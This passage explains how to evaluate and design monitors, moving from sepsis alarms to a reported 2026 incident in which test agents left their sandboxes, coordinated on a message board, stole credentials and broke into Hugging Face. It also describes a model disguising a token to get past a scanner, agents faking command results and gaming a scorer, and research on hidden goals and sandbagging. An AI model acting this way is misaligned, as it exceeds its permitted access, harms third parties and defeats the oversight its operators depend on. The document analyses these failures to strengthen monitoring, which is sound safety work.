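| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The AUROC barely falls, as it should for a real early warning. The original model, running in the background on the same patients, did worse at every site. The warning times apply only to patients the new version caught. The two Michigan studies also defined sepsis differently, so 0.47 and 0.80 are not strictly comparable, but the difference is far too large for the definitions alone to explain.

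The alarm also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded patients who met the criteria before one was available. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The researchers set the threshold so that the alarm caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases there. At this threshold, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

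The new version's measured performance also depends on whether it is evaluated per patient or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it without local adjustment on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when each patient received one score, but it averaged 0.62 when the researchers checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. There were 6 false alerts for every true one under the first method and 24 under the second.

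They argue that scoring by patient overstates the alarm's accuracy. For a patient with sepsis, their test used the highest score from the eight hours before onset, so it left out any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis usually left within hours and had little time to set off a false alarm. If staff muted the alarm for eight hours after each alert, the hourly AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later true one.

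The figure of 0.62 shouldn't be taken as the new version's performance everywhere. At the four health systems in the larger study, all of which had adjusted the model to their own patients, the AUROC for individual scores was 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour horizon. A hospital needs both measurements to know how many patients the alarm finds and what a nurse experiences during a shift.

Even the onset of sepsis may be too late a reference point. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition that both studies of the new version used. People reading a case description for a survey may be quicker to suspect sepsis than a busy doctor. But if the figure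 is roughly right, an alert two hours before the formal onset, the median at the Boston hospitals, comes five hours after treatment should have begun.

### When a useful alarm looks worse

Once doctors act on an alarm, they change the outcomes that a hospital would use to test it. Suppose an alarm flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without an alert, 40 of these 100 would deteriorate, and so would 10 of the other 900. Doctors now treat everyone it flags and prevent 30 of the 40 cases:

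| | If nobody acted on the alerts | After doctors acted |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Share of deteriorating patients whom the alarm flagged | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

The alarm's predictions are as good as before, and it has spared 30 people, but both its accuracy figures have dropped. A hospital that judged it by these figures might switch it off. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, reproduced the effect with a published hospital model. They kept its predictions fixed and simulated extra treatments for the patients it flagged. The more often these treatments took place and succeeded, the further the AUROC fell.

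They propose a correction. For the share of flagged patients who would have deteriorated without the alarm, it is

true share = observed share − C / a,

where a is the share of all patients whom the alarm flags and C is the change in the overall rate of deterioration that the alarm causes. In the example, a is 0.10. The overall rate falls from 50 in 1,000 to 20 in 1,000, so C is −0.03. The formula gives 0.10 + 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.40, the correct 40%.

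C is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened without the alarm. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from how much more often doctors treat patients once the alarm is introduced and how well the treatment works. This requires knowing everything that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, which no one can verify. Their evidence comes from simulations. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet suit a sepsis alarm that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

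A sepsis alarm can also cause a patient to be wrongly recorded as having sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if somebody has ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both. If the patient has a failing organ for some other reason, the record then shows a case of sepsis that the alarm predicted. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis was no more common after the new version was introduced than before. The definition also excludes patients who are never treated, so patient D in the invented ward would count as healthy, and the alarm's AUROC over the whole stay would rise from 0.88 to a perfect 1.00.

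A hospital can avoid both errors by hiding the alerts from staff, as the Boston hospitals did while they collected data. It could also withhold the alerts from a random share of patients after the launch. Ansari and colleagues point out, however, that this may put those patients at risk once doctors rely on the alarm. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts for patient care.

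## Agents outside the monitors' coverage in 2026

In July 2026, during tests, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had monitors that might have responded in time, but they weren't running on those tests. The failure was therefore one of coverage, the share of a system's activity that a monitor reads. This differs from the failure of Epic's original sepsis alarm, which read its patients' records but responded too late.

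### From the first message to the break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI turns off some safeguards for such tests to find out the most a model can do. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the agents could all reach one internal server, which supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. Other agents had already misused this server during training in May.

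Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a shorter post from the same day, confirms the sighting in late May.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One left a note on the package server, asking others for a missing file | No reported alert |
| May 26 | Several reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
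| June 26 | They gained administrator rights on the server | A security alert on June 27. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| July 4 | Their traffic made the server unavailable | An alert on July 5. Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the server and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8 | They reached the internet again and started a new message board | No reported alert |
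| July 10 | One found exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them | No reported alert |
| July 11–13 | They broke into Hugging Face's systems | No reported alert |
| July 19 | They attacked OpenAI's own research systems | A security alert. Staff began to stop the tests |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and announced the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether the breach affected its data.

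The agents triggered the July 19 alert through activity inside OpenAI that was not part of their attack on Hugging Face. While investigating the alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), calls this his favourite detail because it is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible for the attack.

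This alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

The detection delay depends on which event is counted as the start of the failure. It was a little over eight days from the first confirmed disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data, early on July 11, and the attack was over by then. The delay was 68 days from the first note on the package server, although there had been earlier alarms. In another 2026 incident, at least a month passed between access to Australia's Medicare system in June and the discovery of that access in August.

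### Which monitors were running

Before the incident, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered many of the company's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. But OpenAI said they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

Two safeguards from OpenAI's commercial products were also missing. Classifiers normally block dangerous cyber requests, but OpenAI leaves them off in these tests because they would keep the tests from measuring the model's abilities. Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they take effect, wasn't running either. Ordinary security and server monitoring was running, and reacted to side effects such as unusual network traffic, a server outage and strange use of credentials.

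A monitor's overall coverage can be high even if it misses the most dangerous activity. Suppose a company runs 900 coding agents and 100 security tests a day, and a monitor reads only the coding sessions, so its coverage is 90%. If nine out of ten serious failures occur in the security tests, the monitor can catch at most 10% of all serious failures. If it detects 95% of the failures in the sessions it reads, it catches 9.5% of the total (0.10 × 0.95).

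OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in Astra's class, the requirement covers all tool use. But in October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some workloads its agents launched had run without monitoring.

The test score would not have revealed the cheating either. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer, so a cheating agent could have earned a perfect score. But the agents had read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also examine how they had obtained the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this check, which OpenAI wasn't using.

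### One action or a whole sequence

Many safety controls for AI assistants judge one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why this is not enough for a model that works alone for hours or days. The post appeared on July 20, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, but its examples come from earlier internal use of a model built for very long tasks.

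In one example, the model was trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Its user had told it to post the results only on Slack, but the benchmark's public instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at such barriers.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, which works like a password. The model disguised the token and tried again, stating in its reasoning and to the user that it was getting around the scanner. The disguised request contained nothing that a filter examining it alone would flag.

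The same problem could arise at the online shop if its assistant could pay refunds. Suppose any refund above €100 needs an employee's approval. A customer wants €180 back for a jacket, and the assistant makes three payments of €60. Each payment is allowed, but together they break the rule. A monitor can catch this by adding up the payments for each order. A model escaping a sandbox step by step is harder to monitor, because there is no total to check and the monitor has to judge where the steps are leading.

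OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. OpenAI tested the monitor and the other new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, but OpenAI gives no detection rate, number of cases or false-alarm rate. Some of the safeguards had been built in response to such failures, so the replay is weak evidence of how well they handle new ones.

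OpenAI rated all the missed actions as low severity. In one, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out and did nothing, so the rating seems to reflect the outcome more than the action.

### One agent or the whole group

A monitor that reads a whole session still covers only one agent. For an outside view of the July attack, OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board between July 8 and 13, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of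 agents, so most never joined the board.

| What a monitor reads | What it could have seen | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| One action | A connection to Hugging Face | Whether the action served the task |
| One agent's full run | The agent leaving its task to join an attack | Work that other agents had begun or would finish |
| All the agents together | 53 agents that should have been isolated sending 1,188 messages in three hours | Each agent's reasons, unless it also read their runs |

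Reading individual agents' reasoning would have revealed a great deal, because many acknowledged that they were going beyond the task. One wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then continued because the task seemed impossible and its peers were doing it. The reasoning of agents that refused to join could also have exposed the attack. Some described it as unethical and left, but none tried to alert a human.

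The number of agents would also have made detection more likely. If a monitor had a 1% chance of flagging each of the 700 attackers' runs, and its misses were independent, the chance of at least one alarm would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or 99.9%. For the first 53 agents on the message board, it would be 41%. The real chances would be lower, because about 95% of the participants were copies of the same model, and a monitor that misses one copy's attack may miss the others for the same reason. False alarms would also increase with the number of agents.

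Agents with little budget left deliberately risked breaking their own tests to gather information for the others. A monitor that read only one such agent's actions might have misclassified this as clumsiness. Agents also passed work to one another. The agent that started the message board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, which then sent hundreds of assignments. Nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that originated with this coordinator.

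Messages between agents could also look like permission. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization. To catch this, a monitor would have needed to identify the sender as another agent with no authority to approve anything.

A monitor of the whole group could have used much simpler signs. OpenAI had intended the agents to fetch packages from the server, not to leave messages for each other, so counting what they wrote there would probably have exposed the message board within hours, without any judgment of their intentions. The sudden change in the agents' behavior on July 11 would have been another sign. After one of them made a breakthrough, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack jumped from about 20% to over 90%.

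Such a monitor also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had faked command results in at least 96. In all the cases they found, the agents were running small tests of a way to fool the imagined scorer. The agents showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, so it would have been a better guide here than the record of their actions. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors receive. Both accounts could be right if the monitors use a separate log, but neither report explains this.

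### Coverage, response or mechanism?

Missing coverage is the best explanation for the failure between July 8 and 13. A monitor that isn't running provides no evidence about whether reading a model's output works. By July 20, OpenAI had used its whole-session monitor on the long-running model for several weeks, but had not applied it to the ExploitGym agents.

Later tests support this reading. OpenAI ran auto-review on records from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The company also says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, early enough to prevent the harm to Hugging Face.

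But OpenAI had improved its monitoring after the incident, specifically to recognize the kinds of behaviour seen in it. The claim concerns the monitors in use in late August, not those available in early July, so it shows that the warning signs were in the text but not that the older monitors would have recognized them. The result also depends on how openly these agents wrote about their plans, and other models may be less open.

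Before July 8, the main problem was the response to warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. The staff who investigated the June 27 alert identified the message board, but according to the technical report, the leaders handling the July 5 incident were not aware of it. The team that had seen the board in May did not prevent this either. Some readings were abnormal, as at Three Mile Island, so this part of the incident was not outside the monitors' coverage.

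Better coverage might therefore have only produced another alert that did not stop the tests. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June 27 alert was genuine, so this rule would probably have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in.

There is also some evidence that the monitors missed the mechanism of failure. After the July 5 alert, staff removed the exposed credentials and closed the known route to administrator rights. Less than two days after the server returned to service, agents reached the internet by another route. The repair fixed a fault in the server, but the agents still tended to look for such faults when they were stuck.

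OpenAI later found that training had strengthened this tendency. Some agents had received rewards for solutions they reached by tampering with their surroundings. In a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, such probing became more frequent, as did sharing data through forbidden channels. OpenAI discovered both trends only when it reviewed the reasoning after the attack.

It does not say whether its monitors had covered that training run. This was another failure of coverage if they had not; otherwise, either the monitors failed to detect the growing tendency or nobody acted on their alarms. This detail matters more than the July tests for judging whether monitors of written reasoning can catch such a tendency as it develops.

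An even earlier warning was available in the tasks themselves. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and the benchmark's creators had warned that some were impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from these 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as any other:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

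Removing the impossible tasks, or giving agents an accepted way to report them, would have addressed one cause before any agent left its sandbox, but would not have removed the tendency that training had strengthened.

### What outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues investigated the agents' behaviour. The agreed questions excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of July 7 to 13 only. The investigators' report gives a formal period starting on June 26, but nearly all of their data came from July 7 or later. Their investigation therefore did not test the claim that the current monitors would have given more than a day's warning.

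According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to go further, with independent researchers establishing which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse under other conditions. The researchers would also look for the training runs that reinforced the behaviour and check whether the developer's remedies address the causes. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months and suggests starting with narrower investigations that establish the basic facts.

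The July investigation shows how much such work depends on access to transcripts. Wijk and colleagues first had about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI, which contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later supplied nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them and spent an estimated $400,000 in computing credits over six days. An early search for deception missed the faked command results. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the team could not rule out that it had misled them.

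They did check their coverage, however, by picking 100 messages at random from the message board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had sent them. They found the sender of 99, though the true share could still be as low as about 95%. An outside assessor could test a monitor's coverage the same way, by picking 100 actions from a server's log and checking whether the monitor had read the session behind each one.

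## Designing a monitor for the phase where a failure can still be stopped

Reading every session is of little use if a monitor's readings are the same for a failing session as for a normal one. Developers can reduce this risk by starting from the harm and working backwards:

1. Name the harm.
2. Write down the chain of events that leads to it, phase by phase.
3. List the available signals, with the reading each gives during the failure and in normal operation.
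4. Find the earliest phase in which a signal separates the two and leaves time to act.
5. Test the monitor on planted faults, which are known failures introduced on purpose.
6. Make someone responsible for responding.

These steps draw on control engineering, industrial safety and recent tests of AI auditors. The example here is an online camera shop whose AI agent handles refunds. A customer asks for a refund and posts the camera back, the warehouse scans the parcel, and the agent looks up the scan and orders a payment. The shop sends the day's payment orders to its bank at 6 p.m. It makes about 140 refunds a day, averaging €300 each.

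### From the harm back to the cause

A description of a failure needs to include who loses what, and when the loss becomes final. "The agent makes mistakes" is too vague to monitor. Here the shop pays for a camera that the customer keeps, and the loss becomes final when the bank receives the order at 6 p.m.

When the warehouse system is busy, it sends an empty reply (cause). The agent should try again later, and nearly always does. Occasionally it instead concludes that the parcel has arrived (internal state) and orders the payment (behaviour). The bank then pays for a camera that the shop never gets back (harm).

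| Phase | Signal | Normal refund | Faulty refund | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Empty replies from the warehouse system | About 20 a day | About 20 a day | Hours |
| Internal state | A probe for "the parcel has arrived" | High | High | Hours |
| Behaviour | The agent's written reasoning | "Return confirmed" | "Return confirmed" | Hours |
| Behaviour | A scan on record when the agent orders the payment | Present | Missing | Until 6 p.m. |
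| Harm | Total refunds that day | €38,000 to €46,000 | €600 higher, but still in that range | None |
| Harm | The customer's rating | 5 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 | None |
| Harm | Monthly stock count | Complete | One camera short | None |

Only the missing scan and the stock count distinguish the two cases, and the stock count comes weeks too late. Signals from closer to the mechanism are not always better. The empty replies cause the failure, but an alarm for each of them would nearly always be false. The probe and the written reasoning don't help because the agent is mistaken rather than deceptive, and has concluded that the parcel arrived, as it does in a normal refund.

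The shop should compare every payment order with the warehouse's scans. Checking earlier would gain little, since the shop can cancel a payment until 6 p.m. However, an order placed at 5:59 leaves only one minute to cancel, so the software should hold the payment automatically instead of waiting for a person. If the agent paid customers instantly, the shop would have to delay payments to leave time to act, which would inconvenience honest customers.

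### When a log is enough to detect a fault

The table compares one faulty refund with one normal refund. Control engineers use a stricter condition, diagnosability, which covers every history, or sequence of events, that a system could produce. The log records only some of the events in each history. A fault is diagnosable if, within a bounded number of events after it occurs, every history with the same log also contains the fault. Sampath and colleagues introduced this condition in 1995, and *Distributed Analysis for Diagnosability in Concurrent Systems* (2015) restates it.

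In symbols, let s be a history that ends with the fault f, let t be a continuation of it, and let L(h) be the log that a history h leaves. Then f is diagnosable if there is a number n such that, for every s and every t with at least n events,

if L(u) = L(st), then u contains f, for every possible history u.

Whether the camera shop meets this condition depends on what it logs:

| Contents of the log | History | What happens | What the log shows |
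|---|---|---|---|
| Without scans (fails) | Normal | Request, scan, payment order, rating | Request, payment order, rating |
| Without scans (fails) | Faulty | Request, agent misreads the empty reply, payment order, rating | Request, payment order, rating |
| With scans (passes) | Normal | Request, scan, payment order, rating | Request, scan, payment order, rating |
| With scans (passes) | Faulty | Request, agent misreads the empty reply, payment order, rating | Request, payment order, rating |

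Without scans, the two logs are identical and can stay identical however many messages and new orders follow. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) defines a fault as not diagnosable if, for any delay you choose, some fault-free history leaves the same log as a history in which the fault happened at least that long ago. In Bajaj's terms, the blind spot here is incidental because the warehouse has the scans, but it would be structural if the shop had no other signals.

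With scans, the logs differ at the payment order, the first event after the fault, so n = 1 is enough for this pair. But a fault is diagnosable only if every pair passes. Suppose the shop lets customers keep a camera that arrived broken. A legitimate refund can then also leave the log "request, payment order, rating", so the fault is no longer diagnosable. Recording a reason for each refund would help only if someone other than the agent confirmed it, because a mistaken agent may record a wrong reason.

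The bound n also matters. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, distinguishes faults that an observer can detect immediately, within a fixed number of steps, or only eventually. In one of its example systems, a fault always becomes visible eventually, but the system may produce normal output for any number of steps before then. A shop that counts its stock whenever someone finds the time has the same problem. To prevent the loss, the shop needs a bound that ends before 6 p.m.

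The condition also assumes that the same events always leave the same log, which is rarely true of real equipment. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) extends it to systems in which the same events can leave different logs. If the camera shop's log loses one scan in 500, a missing scan no longer proves a fault, because a normal refund may leave the same record. The fault then fails the strict test, but the check is still worth having, because at 140 refunds a day lost scans would cause about two false alarms a week.

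### A pair of indicators for each barrier

The scan check is a barrier between the agent's mistake and the shop's loss, but it can fail too. For example, a software update might let some payments bypass it. The shop therefore has to monitor the check as well, and experience from heavy industry shows that companies can easily choose the wrong measure for this.

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. A panel chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker then examined safety at BP's five US refineries. BP had paid close attention to personal injury rates, which were improving. These rates reflect accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Preventing explosions depends on process safety, which deals with faults such as leaks, corrosion and excess pressure.

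The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had mistaken better injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, which helped create "a false sense of confidence". The panel's mandate excluded the causes of the explosion, so its report doesn't show that a better indicator would have prevented it. But the mistake is a general one. Whewell writes in *Performance Indicators*, a paper from an offshore regulator's perspective, that even the most comprehensive indicators of occupational safety will not control major hazards.

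The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide also known as HSG254, recommends two indicators for every important barrier:

- A lagging indicator shows whether the barrier has achieved its purpose. For a maintenance programme, this could be the number of breakdowns of safety-critical equipment caused by wear.
- A leading indicator comes from a routine check that the barrier is working as intended. For the same programme, it could be the share of safety-critical equipment that staff have inspected on schedule.

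A lagging indicator can count near misses, so it can be useful before a disaster happens. The guide has companies choose the lagging indicator first, because they cannot pick a sensible leading indicator until they know what the barrier should achieve. It also recommends having only a few indicators, since busy managers soon lose interest in a long list. Each leading indicator needs a tolerance, the point at which a deviation is reported to senior management. The management team sets the tolerance, rather than the person who does the work, so that managers decide when to intervene.

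At the camera shop, the leading indicator could be the share of payment orders that go through the scan check, with no bypasses tolerated. The lagging indicator could be the number of refunded cameras missing from the monthly stock count. For OpenAI in July 2026, the share of agent tests that its monitors read would have been a useful leading indicator.

The two indicators are most informative when they disagree:

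| Leading indicator | Lagging indicator | Likely explanation, according to HSG254 | Example at the camera shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Good | The leading indicator is too far removed from the critical control | The shop measures how many staff have finished a general refund course, which has little effect on the agent |
| Good | Poor | The control is ineffective | Every payment goes through the scan check, but some customers send back empty boxes |

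Good results on both do not guarantee safety. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) cautions that leading indicators do not predict the future either, although they give a company a chance to act on developments.

### Testing with planted faults

The leading indicator shows only that the scan check is running. To find out whether the check works, staff can submit payment orders for test customers whose parcels have not arrived and count how many the software holds. They should also include unusual but harmless cases, such as two cameras in one box, to see whether these cause false alarms.

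A perfect score in a small test is weak evidence. A check that catches only 86% of faults would still catch 20 out of 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on 60 planted faults raises the lowest plausible detection rate to about 95%.

Researchers test auditors of language models in much the same way. In 2025, Marks and colleagues described an auditing game in which human research teams had to find the hidden goal of a model trained to keep it secret. People can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore gave the same challenge to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. Under realistic conditions, a single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability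 tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and a search through the training data were key to winning. The team had used this game to develop the agents, so the figures may be too favourable.

One hidden goal in one model says little about auditing in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. There were 14 behaviours, each planted in two ways and combined with two kinds of training against confessing. An investigating agent questioned each model and submitted 10 guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Everyday chat was enough to reveal some behaviours, such as flattery. Overall success depended heavily on which extra tool the agent had:

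| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Asking the model to write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Supplying the opening words of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

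Tools that read or alter activations did worse than the best prompting methods, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's earlier result. The games used different models and agents, among other differences, so neither result shows which tools are better in general. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal useful evidence and still not help, because the agent used the tool too little, could not separate signal from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A test of a monitor should therefore include whoever interprets its output.

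The way the researchers planted a behaviour mattered just as much. Some models learned it from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on the models trained on documents. It helped much less on the models trained on conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. A developer who tested the auditor only on faults planted through documents would greatly overestimate how well it works.

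Tests with planted faults also need convincing decoys. In a UK AI Security Institute exercise, a red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. The others performed normally but had harmless quirks, such as using double negatives or switching languages. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that after 160 hours of work, the blue team had classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three decoys. When the rules allowed it to train the models further, it classified two correctly, still below the 2.5 expected from random guessing. Five models and one blue team are too few to establish a detection rate, but the exercise could reveal false accusations only because it included decoys.

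Small changes in how an auditor works can also change the result. In Petri, one language model invents a scenario and plays the user and the environment. The model under test responds, and judge models score its behaviour. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave the auditing model extra material for coding scenarios and compared the scores for reward hacking on a scale from 1 to 10. Transcripts from a related benchmark raised the scores in all four pairings of auditor and tested model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. A real codebase, which other researchers had used to make audits more realistic, lowered the scores in two pairings, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3.

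The transcripts may have mattered less than it seems. Giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the increase, perhaps because the abstract explained how to provoke the behaviour. A low score can therefore mean that the model behaves well or that the auditor didn't know how to test it. Planted faults can distinguish these cases, provided the auditor has the same instructions and material as in the real audit.

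### How many alarms people can handle

The scan check can't help when the shop lets a customer keep a broken camera, because there is no parcel to scan. Someone has to judge whether the customer's story was credible. A language model could do this by reading the conversations, but as with probes, even a low error rate would cause many false alarms.

Suppose a company supplies the refund agent to thousands of shops. It records 1 million conversations, or traces, a day, and in 10 of them the agent makes a refund it should have refused. A fast screening monitor catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations:

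- correct alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is correct. If each takes five minutes to check, the company needs more than 100 people working eight hours a day to find nine bad refunds. It could instead send the flagged conversations to a slower confirming monitor that catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the numbers become manageable:

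| | Failures flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Correct alarms | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening monitor only | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 834 hours a day |
| Screening and confirming monitors | 8 or 9 | 100 | 8% | 9 hours a day |

The estimate of about 100 false alarms is optimistic. The harmless conversations that reach the confirming monitor are the 10,000 that the screening monitor flagged, not a random sample, and whatever triggered the first monitor may also trigger the second. If the confirming monitor wrongly flags 30% of them, 3,000 false alarms remain.

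Two monitors may make the same errors even if they use quite different methods. In the sandbagging exercise, the harmless quirks made transcripts look suspicious to the blue team and also caused false alarms in probes, which read activations instead of text. Two language models trained on similar data and reading the same conversation could easily share more errors.

If the company instead runs both monitors on everything and responds to an alarm from either, shared errors increase the share of failures that go undetected. Independent monitors would together miss 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of failures. If the screening monitor also misses every failure that the confirming monitor misses, together they miss 5%. With independent errors, this arrangement would also double false alarms to roughly 20,000 a day.

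The company can measure how often the two monitors raise the same false alarms instead of assuming that their errors are independent. It could take 500 of the screening monitor's alarms that people have found to be false and run the confirming monitor on those cases. The confirming monitor would raise about five false alarms if the errors were independent, and about 150 at the 30% rate in the example. To measure how often both monitors miss the same failure, the company has to plant faults, because it doesn't know about the real failures that both miss.

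The company can also use the size of a payment to decide which ones to check. If the agent can spend at most €50 on a goodwill refund without approval, the company could check only a sample of these small payments, accepting some losses to keep the workload manageable for people.

### Someone to respond

A correct alarm is useless if nobody acts on it. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to the ExploitGym tests but let them continue. HSG254 requires a follow-up to every deviation beyond the tolerance, because there is little point in collecting the data otherwise.

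At the camera shop, held payments could go to a clerk on duty, or to a deputy when the clerk is away. The clerk sees the order and the missing scan, asks the warehouse to look for the parcel, and then releases or cancels the payment. If neither person responds by 6 p.m., the payment stays on hold. An honest customer then waits another day, but the shop doesn't lose a camera because nobody was available to check. The clerk also needs the authority to stop the agent from issuing refunds, because three missing scans within an hour suggest a common cause that cancelling individual payments wouldn't fix.

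The planted faults should test this part too. If staff insert a few test orders without warning the clerk, the shop can measure the time from the payment order to the clerk's decision. A check that holds every test payment can still fail if the clerk routinely releases them.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access similar to that of an AI company's employees. The evaluators would check whether monitors cover the important activity of internal agents and reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether staff escalate and review the flags properly. One senior employee would be formally accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

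METR tried part of this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems for internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The exercise was short and narrow. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously because models and safeguards change quickly.

### Causes that nobody listed

To begin the procedure, someone has to imagine a chain of events. The camera shop thought of empty replies from the warehouse system, but a customer can also return a box containing a brick. The warehouse scans the parcel, the agent orders the payment, and the check passes. Even the scan is a proxy, because it shows that a parcel arrived, while the shop needs to know whether the camera is in it.

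Testing the monitor on planted faults doesn't solve this problem, because the people who design the tests work from the same list of causes as the people who design the monitor. A high detection rate on planted faults shows only that the monitor detects faults like those. Anthropic warns that the behaviours researchers plant in its test models may be unrepresentative of those in real models.

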